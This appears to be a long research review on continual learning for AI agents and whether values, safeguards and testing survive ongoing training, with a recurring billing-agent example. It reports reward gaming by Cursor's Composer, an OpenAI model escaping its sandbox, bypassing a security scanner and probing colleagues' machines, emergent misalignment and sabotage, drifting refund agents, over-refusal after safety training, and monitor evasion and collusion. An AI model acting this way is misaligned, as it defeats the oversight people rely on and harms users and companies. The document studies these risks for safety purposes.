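Most language models have no memory layer of this kind. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and again reports fast learning with very little forgetting. Both papers tested models on factual questions. A fact like the old module's use of euros might fit in a few slots, but knowing which complaints matter to the finance team might involve much more of the network.

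### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger and colleagues found that training a model on a passage barely helped it answer questions about the passage, but training it on a better version of the passage did help. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a text and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the text's implications. Training on this list then updates an adapter. For the billing system, a note that one module stores whole euros might become several statements, such as that a value of 50 there means 50 euros and that a refund function must multiply by 100.

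SEAL has two loops. The inner loop trains the model on a self-edit, which is training material the model wrote from a text, and then tests it on questions about that text without showing it the text. The outer loop rewards the model for self-edits that led to good scores, which teaches it to write more useful ones. Self-edits written before this training raised accuracy from 33.5% to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%.

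In a second experiment, a very small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with the right training.

SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and evaluating a model. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if tested one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which the billing company's documents don't include. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, but a model that has misunderstood a document would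 probably repeat the mistake in its questions.

### Weights for the text at hand

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model reads, using the text as training data. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes these updates as self-supervised, meaning nobody has to supply answers or rewards. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), one set of weights changes during reading, and a second set, fixed by earlier training, determines the first set's starting values.

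The main attraction of updating weights during use is that it can help models handle long texts. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, attribute part of the difficulty with long contexts to dilution, in which a relevant passage gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the surrounding text grows. Writing out more reasoning soon stopped helping, but a small amount of training on the text raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on two sets of long-document tests. They consider this training a better use of computing at inference time than more reasoning.

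A program can discard these updates when the model finishes the text, so they need not cause any later damage, but then the agent has learned nothing lasting. If the program keeps the updates, they again risk overwriting earlier abilities.

Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI, avoids training at the moment of use altogether. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to read a document and predict the adapter that training would have produced. They adjust this network, $H_\phi$, to make the following small:

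$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first set of probabilities comes from the original model with document $c$ in its context, and the second from a model that has the predicted adapter and sees only the question $x$. This closely resembles self-distillation, except that the compute-intensive training happens once, in advance, over many documents. After that, processing a new document takes less than a second.

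On a standard reading test, the model with the adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its context. Compressing the text to 40% of its length would have given about the same result. On a simpler test, recalling one number hidden in a long document, the model was almost perfect up to 40,000 tokens, although its context window held only 8,000. The adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, while keeping a 128,000-token text in the context took over 12 gigabytes.

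Doc-to-LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so a company can undo the learning by removing the adapter. This makes it safer for earlier abilities than most of these methods. But it still stores the content of a document, so the agent must first write or find a useful one.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor comes closest to continual training in real use, giving its coding model Composer new weights as often as every five hours. Almost all public information about this training comes from Cursor, which has a commercial interest in showing that the model keeps improving.

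Most of Composer's ability comes from training before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Jackson and colleagues explain that simulated coding jobs imitate the user's computer well but the user poorly. Live training is meant to fill that gap by using what people do after the model acts, such as whether they keep its edits or send a dissatisfied reply.

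The reward for Cursor Tab, the edit predictor, shows the idea in a simpler form. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it, an accepted suggestion might earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being right. The reward that Cursor actually used was more complicated.

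Before release, a new version of Composer must pass tests that include Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, as one would expect for a model that was already good.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking questions worked like staying silent under the simpler reward, except that nothing in the new reward ever made it worthwhile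 to stop. The share of replies that contained edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done, and each trick amounts to a bug report. Composer usually gets its feedback within the hour. The argument is plausible for code that someone reads in that time, but less so for billing errors that take weeks to notice. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as its agents take on longer jobs, and is still adapting its training to this.

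Cursor also has far more data than one customer could supply. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see any progress because the signal is so noisy. Training on that scale can teach Composer what programmers generally like, but one company's old module would have little effect on what it learns. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring back the problem of too little data.

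### From three tasks to three months

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, doubt that frequent weight updates will work. They consider test-time training and sparse updates still prone to forgetting, and propose that an agent keep its experience in a separate memory and move it into the weights only occasionally. Each update would then use more data, and there would be fewer chances to damage earlier abilities. They have not yet built this design.

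The experiments are far shorter than the billing job. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills in sequence, and Tiwari and colleagues' main sequence had three tasks. Lin and colleagues' series of 1,000 facts was longer, but the facts were all of one kind. Most of the models had between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. The researchers also supplied either correct answers or a program to mark the work.

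A loss too small to detect after three updates could be serious after hundreds. Suppose each update preserved 99.9% of an earlier ability and the losses compounded. After three updates, the model would still have 99.7% of that ability. With one update every five hours, it would have 65% after three months, or 432 updates. Real losses might level off, but an experiment with three tasks can't show whether they do.

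Continual training has worked over longer periods in simpler systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, during which 25 versions of a product entered production while older ones stayed in use. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. But those models only had to predict when maintenance was needed, and the right answer eventually became clear from the machines. A comparable test for agents would train one large model through several hundred varied jobs over a few months, then retest it on the jobs from the first week.

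## Do a model's values and safeguards survive further training?

A billing agent could keep all its programming skill through three months of further training and still become more likely to help someone steal customers' card numbers. Its skill and good conduct depend on the same weights, and a developer who retests only its skill will miss any damage to its conduct.

In most experiments on this problem, researchers choose a dataset, fine-tune a model on it and test the result. In a smaller number, agents gather their own experience, nearly always in a simulation. Evidence from systems that learned from real users is rare, and the best-known case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

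### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, imitated a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals. The other half were harmless requests that looked harmful, included so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They then trained it on harmless data for one ordinary task: school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing Python code.

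Alssum and colleagues found that the model answered 66.0% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, 46.4% after the code training and 6.2% after the training on film reviews. Like Chan, they treat this as a form of forgetting, and they tried six methods designed to prevent it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Training minimises

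$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}$ is the loss on the customer's data, $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after safety training, $F_i$ estimates how much the safety behaviour depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Dark experience replay (DER) protects the model's answers instead of its weights. The developer stores some harmful requests $x$ in a set $\mathcal{B}$, along with the scores $z$ that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then penalises any departure from those scores:

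$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2\big]$$

A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them only to check each training step. Suppose training on the customer's data would change two weights by $(3, -1)$, while training on the stored examples would change them by $(0, 1)$. These changes move the second weight in opposite directions, so A-GEM leaves that weight alone and applies $(3, 0)$.

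Refresh learning mixes stored safety examples into the new training and adds a small unlearning step each time to stop the model memorising them. Learning without Forgetting needs no stored examples and instead keeps the network's internal activity on the customer's data close to that of the safe model. MagMax is applied only after training. For each weight, it compares the change made by safety training with the change at the end of the customer's training and keeps the larger.

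| Method | Harmful requests answered after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful requests answered after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
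| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

The methods that store safety examples did best. With DER, the model lost 2.8 points in mathematics, about a ninth of its score, and almost stopped answering harmful requests. Refresh learning made the model even safer but lowered its score on the film reviews by eight points. EWC protected safety poorly after training on mathematics and lowered the model's code score by more than half.

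In a harder test, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful requests with harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 77% to 87% of harmful requests. DER kept this below 6%, and A-GEM kept it between 7% and 17%. Learning without forgetting appeared to do as well as before, but its three reported rates match those for clean data to the decimal, which could be a copying error. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the model trained with this method answered 55.6% of harmful requests.

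DER's second drawback is that it can make a model refuse more harmless requests, which the task scores don't measure. After the mathematics training with some harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. A billing agent with this fault might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program.

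DER used only 250 safety examples in the mathematics test, and still worked with 50. A company could probably obtain that many. But the experiment included only one task after safety training, whereas three months of work would involve many. The models also had at most seven billion parameters, and the researchers had added the safety training themselves just beforehand. A leading model's safety training is much more extensive.

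### Training examples with large gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* looks for the training examples that most damage a model's safeguards. An example's gradient lists the weight changes that would reduce the model's loss on it fastest, and the gradient's length measures how strongly the example pushes the weights to change. The researchers ranked 15,000 harmless instructions with answers by gradient length, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples each.

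The original model answered 2.1% of harmful requests. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, it answered 18.4%, compared with 12.7% after training on randomly selected examples and 5.8% after training on examples with gradients near the median. The three selection methods ranked in the same order for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Many of the large gradients came from examples that gave very short answers to questions the model would normally have answered with a paragraph. The researchers suspect that such examples undo alignment training and return the model towards its behaviour after pretraining. Consistent with this, models trained on these examples ended up closer to the pretrained model and further from the aligned one. But the gradients showed only a modest tendency to point back towards the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer.

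They propose skipping these examples. The program drops the examples in each batch with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch closest to the median. They tested this on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 10.2% of harmful requests instead of 36.7%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 18.3% instead of 44.2%. Training on a random fifth of each batch left Qwen2.5-7B at 31.1%, so using less data explains only a little of the improvement. Results varied widely between stages.

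Average task scores were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better, and the method needs no safety examples, but it takes 51% more computation. It may also have a drawback for a company, because examples with large gradients, where the right answer differs greatly from what the model would have said, may be the ones it most needs the model to learn. The old billing module that stores whole euros is one such example. A program that skipped it would keep the model safe partly by not teaching it something it needs for the job.

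### Fifteen measures of alignment

Refusal is the easiest part of alignment to test, but training can change other parts too. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, flattery, social bias, following instructions, and stated attitudes to shutdown and power. They trained four open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics or programming. For each, they compared training the model to copy example answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

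Copying moved the measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.5. A statistical test with a five-point margin classed 18 of 60 results as shifted after copying and three after reinforcement learning. All three were in the largest model, which refused more attempts to trick it and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more facts. This fits with what Shenfeld and colleagues found, that reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting.

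The largest shifts were in safety, factual accuracy and what Elcock and colleagues call controllability, which includes accepting correction and not seeking power. After copying, 28 results improved and 30 got worse. The controllability scores come from the models' answers to written questions, which are weak evidence of what an agent would do if someone tried to shut it down.

Drift began early in training. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score had fallen by 7.4 points at the first test during its mathematics training, and by 11.8 at the end. In some models, the tendency to flatter changed early and then partly recovered, but the network's internal activity kept moving away from its starting point. Elcock and colleagues therefore think stopping training early is unlikely to prevent drift fully, because substantial drift can occur by the time the model has learned the task.

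A penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities helped. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3, though it undid good changes as well as bad ones. A similar penalty barely helped in the gradient experiments, where Qwen2.5-7B still answered 33.5% of harmful requests. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since the weakest one Elcock and colleagues tried also did little.

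### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals does harm when someone asks it to. In emergent misalignment, narrow training makes a model give harmful answers even to ordinary questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues described this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over humans.

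Most answers from the model trained on insecure code were not misaligned. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. So the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

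Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives evidence that narrow training switches on a pattern of internal activity that resembles a bad character and is already present in the model. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

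They also disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The difference may come from the training data or from how strictly each paper defines a misaligned model. If larger models are more susceptible, results from small models will understate the risk to leading ones.

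Early stopping may work better against misalignment caused by narrow training than against ordinary drift. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping in between avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. For models that outsiders can train only through a company's service, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly, which may give developers some warning.

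In most of these experiments, someone chose bad examples on purpose, which a company training an agent on its billing work would not do. An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), is closer to that company's situation. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which the training had not rewarded. An agent that learns to pass the invoice tests without fixing the invoices might therefore develop other harmful behavior too. But the researchers had told the model about the cheats, and they trained it before release.

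### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

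OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably increased flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user increased flattery, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

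OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery.

In this case, user feedback helped make a real model behave worse, much as the imaginary CodeBot learned that giving in satisfies its users. OpenAI collected the ratings, then trained and released a new version, so this was not continual learning in the strict sense. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

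### Agents that train on their users' reactions

Some researchers have shortened this loop to a few conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains a personal agent while people use it. After each reply, a judge model reads what happened next, such as the user's response or the result of a command. It rates the reply as good, bad or neither several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the user's message contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint, and the agent's model learns from the hint through a form of self-distillation.

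Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, so he objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. A larger model played the users, and the agent ran on Qwen3-4B. The agent retrained after every 16 samples and passed once its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

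The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions when all three users shared one model (11.6 for the student) and 15.0 when each user had a separate model. An agent that kept its weights fixed and used the memory program Mem0 needed about 15 in both cases, so changing the weights was clearly faster only when the users shared a model.

In the homework case, the reward came from the student's satisfaction and included no penalty for deceiving the school. In the shared version, one set of weights learned both to disguise the homework and to grade it. But Wang and colleagues measured only how well the agent suited its users, not whether it became more willing to deceive people in other situations. Avoiding numbered lists, one of the habits it learned, is a small change of style. The experiment is therefore evidence of how quickly users can reshape an agent, not of a change in its values.

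### Agents that learn from their own notes and tools

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of agents before and after they learned from their own experience. Safety fell in one agent even though its weights did not change. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through three rounds of software repairs and summarised its successful strategies as notes. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context window. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

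A company could delete the notes, but it would first have to notice the problem, and people who read these notes about software repairs might have found nothing to object to.

Shao and colleagues tested a situation similar to the billing job. They wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which certain actions had earned good ratings, then gave each agent a new request. In one service example, past refunds had coincided with high ratings, and the agent offered a refund the customer had not asked for. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases overall. Without the histories, none of them did. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the experiment measures how agents respond to misleading experience, but not how often real work would produce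 such experience.

They also let one customer service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. A company that checks its agent monthly might easily miss such a change until it has paid out a lot of money.

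The decline was more gradual when models trained themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. All the models Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. An agent for operating computers no longer regularly refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites.

Agents can also reuse unsafe tools they made themselves. One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time. An agent that wrote a new tool for every task might make many of the same mistakes, so this rate may partly reflect careless programming as well as the effect of experience.

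Simple remedies only partly helped. Telling the software agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Shao and colleagues did not try DER or the gradient method, which might have done better.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports similar results from controlled tests. Agents abandoned rules from their training after being rewarded repeatedly for breaking them, and in groups they copied other agents that had broken the rules. Earlier alignment training by reinforcement learning gave limited protection. In all these experiments the agents learned from experience, but researchers had built the situations and set the rewards.

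### How soon an agent might drift

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that an agent's behaviour changes markedly after about 1,000 interactions. The figure comes from a simulation, and Chu warns that it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Chu credits it to Lam and colleagues, whose *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's notes lose detail and become less accurate as it repeatedly summarises them. In another simulation, reported in *Agent Drift* (2026), drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

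If the billing agent had 20 interactions a day, it would reach 73 interactions on the fourth day and 1,000 after 50 days. The two simulations define drift differently, and neither number comes from agents doing real work. In the model Lam and colleagues use, an agent drifts faster when its experiences are more varied. An agent that processes similar invoices every day might therefore stay close to its original behaviour for much longer than one that also handles complaints, refunds and changes to the code.

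## Can a system that keeps changing be tested and corrected?

Even a model that does not learn after deployment can be hard to test if it works for long enough. OpenAI gave an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of staff began using the model under monitoring, they saw behaviour that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed.

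### OpenAI's long-running model

In one case, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for posting them on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment, should have blocked the upload, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its work. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

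In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model bypassed the scanner. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI's safeguards judged actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

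OpenAI paused access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. It found that a model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in later use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, which suggests that some of the bad behaviour came from forgetting. A new monitor reviews the whole run so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

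OpenAI tested the safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model searched through other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out, and OpenAI might have rated this case differently if the command had worked.

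The results are encouraging, but OpenAI published no counts or rates. Outsiders can't tell how many situations it replayed, how often the monitor raised a false alarm, or how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes. The replays were also inexact, because the model did not always attempt the same action again. And tests made from known failures can't measure how well the safeguards catch new kinds of failure.

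OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it did not give the number of sessions, which determines how reassuring this is. An incident rate of 1% would produce no incidents in 300 sessions about 5% of the time, as would a rate of 0.1% in 3,000 sessions.

### Testing an agent with months of memory

A learning agent is even harder to test because it keeps changing after its developer tests it, and testers have to recreate what it remembers as well as the situation it is in.

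In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues note that automated tools can now put a model through thousands of scenarios before release. They see three options for testing an agent with months of memory: writing an artificial memory bank, testing copies of the agent at intervals during its real work, or testing it without the memory and hoping that the results carry over.

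Mallen objected to artificial memory because testers can match the size of a real memory but not the chain of events behind it. In September, for example, the billing agent might refund a disputed invoice and note that the customer was pleased. In an October session, it might read the note and write a script to speed up such refunds. In a November session, it might run the script on accounts that the finance team has frozen. None of these steps looks dangerous alone, and a tester writing fake notes in August would have had to imagine all three.

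At 20 interactions a day, the agent has 1,800 in 90 days. If each interaction left one of only two possible notes, there would be $2^{1800}$ possible histories, a number with 542 digits. Most of them would probably lead to similar behavior, so testers would not need to try them all. But Shao and colleagues' customer service agent behaved steadily for 60 rounds before it suddenly got worse, so testing it after 50 rounds would have missed the change.

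Testers could avoid inventing a history by copying a real memory bank. They would then need access to the customer's private data, and their results would apply to only one company's agent. The test environment would also have to match the copied memories. An agent that remembers 40,000 customers might well realise it is in a test if it finds only 50 in the database.

Testing an agent without its memory takes far fewer resources. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that such tests will be enough for agents that learn through text and can't drift far. For other agents, they expect these tests to be less reliable than today's tests.

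### Testing snapshots on a schedule

A snapshot of the billing agent would include its weights, notes, scripts and tool settings at one moment. The developer could test a new snapshot every week and restore the previous one if the new one failed. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends something similar for any system whose weights all change in retraining. Drift can then affect every task at once, so the developer has to rerun the full set of tests against a frozen baseline and keep the old version in case they need to restore it.

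The main drawback is cost. By the same arithmetic as for OpenAI's sessions, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000. At $10 per realistic run, testing one snapshot would cost $30,000. Daily tests over 90 days would cost $2.7 million for a single company's agent. Weekly tests over the same period would cost about $390,000, but an agent that went wrong just after one test could keep working for almost a week before the next one.

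A developer who tests a model also learns little about how it will behave after the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models built to look safe in tests of their behaviour but become much less safe after a single step of further training on ordinary instructions. The damage persisted after hundreds of steps, and it also appeared with training data that had not been used to build the models. Testers therefore can't rule out this weakness by looking at a model's answers. Because the weakness was created on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident.

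### Limiting where an update can act

A cap on the distance from the tested version depends on a good measure of distance. The simplest is the share of decisions that change, but a useful update is supposed to change some of them. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, therefore measure only the changes that the developer did not intend. Before training, the developer commits to a region $E$ of inputs, such as medical questions, where the update may change the model's decisions. The developer also publishes a digital fingerprint of this commitment so that nobody can redraw the region later. Testers then give the old and new models the same inputs and measure the leakage, the share of decisions outside the region that changed:

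$$\lambda = P(\text{decision changes} \mid x \notin E)$$

This doesn't require correct answers, so a company could use its everyday traffic. If the region covers a share $m$ of the traffic, and the update changes a share $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ of decisions inside it, the total share that changes is

$$\phi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda$$

One update taught a model a new policy that was meant to affect 8.9% of the traffic, and it changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% cap on total change would have blocked the update even if it had changed nothing else.

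Usama and Qadir tested models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, mainly on multiple-choice questions. When they trained adapters for a new subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the intended region. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss the changes outside it. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions on non-medical questions but raised accuracy on them by only 1.1 percentage points. About 4.4% of all non-medical decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% went from right to wrong, and the rest of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

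Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models outside the region, and a similar measurement predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Leakage could be reduced by training the new model to match the old one's decisions on prompts in the same format as its real work, which required no correct answers. This cut leakage to between a third and a seventh of its previous level for adapters that taught a new subject and for some that taught a policy. The testers could then certify that it was below 5% using a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. For rule-like updates, matching the old model on generic text instead either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Large intended improvements survived, but one of two models lost part of a small medical improvement.

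The limits on individual updates add up, as with CodeBot's refusals. If the limit is 5% per update, the total reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace, and there is no longer any guarantee.

The method works for decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether to approve a refund, but no update passed in open-ended chat. Even with no change to the model, processing requests in different groups altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its chat responses. Much of the billing agent's work, such as writing code and letters to customers, is closer to chat than to multiple choice.

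### Repeating character training

As well as measuring drift, developers could try to reverse it before each release, for example with the daily character training that Subramani and colleagues suggest.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that repeating a small amount of the original safety training can help preserve its effects. When models that had finished alignment training were trained further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of direct requests for harmful content rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original training, about 5% of the total, kept the rate near 2%. Scores on tests of the models' values also fell after the chemistry training, and the safety examples mostly restored them.

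At that price, a company could easily afford to repeat safety training at every release. But this was one round of training on teaching material, and an agent that learns by reinforcement learning might change in ways the old examples don't cover. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) says it is unclear whether character training survives later reinforcement learning. It also cites work in which a small share of conflicting data erased the effects of some earlier alignment training. A billing job that rewarded an agent for misleading customers could supply such data every day. Repeated training could also improve a model's answers on safety tests without changing what it does on a long task, so developers would still have to test each version.

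### Updates that people can read and reverse

Mistakes are easier to correct when an agent stores its lessons as text than when it learns by changing its weights. If the billing agent saved a bad rule on day 40 and the company discovers it on day 60, staff can delete that rule and keep the other lessons. If the agent had changed its weights instead, they would probably have to restore the snapshot from day 40 and lose 20 days of learning.

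People may read a harmful note without noticing the harm, as could have happened with Shao and colleagues' notes on software repairs. If an agent could use an unreadable memory bank without writing any text, it could also reason at length without anyone seeing it, and developers might no longer be able to rely on monitors that read its reasoning.

Subramani and colleagues, who raise this concern, also describe a way to make weight changes easier to control. A monitor checks each output before the agent learns from it. If the billing agent proposes an improper refund, the monitor rejects it and the agent tries again, and only the approved attempt goes into training. They don't expect this to make the agent much less capable. Redoing a decision from an hour earlier, however, would require many stored snapshots, which could become impractical for an agent with a large memory bank.

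A developer could monitor the agent with a weaker model that it trusts, freezing the monitor's weights and keeping it away from the agent's memory so that the agent can't influence it. But the monitor would then have less information about the job than the agent has. Giving the monitor access to the agent's memory would fix this, but the two could then use the memory to cooperate against the developer. The agent also mustn't learn from the monitor's verdicts, because training on them would teach it to get past the monitor. A related problem can arise even without retraining. OpenAI warns that a model working for long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots.

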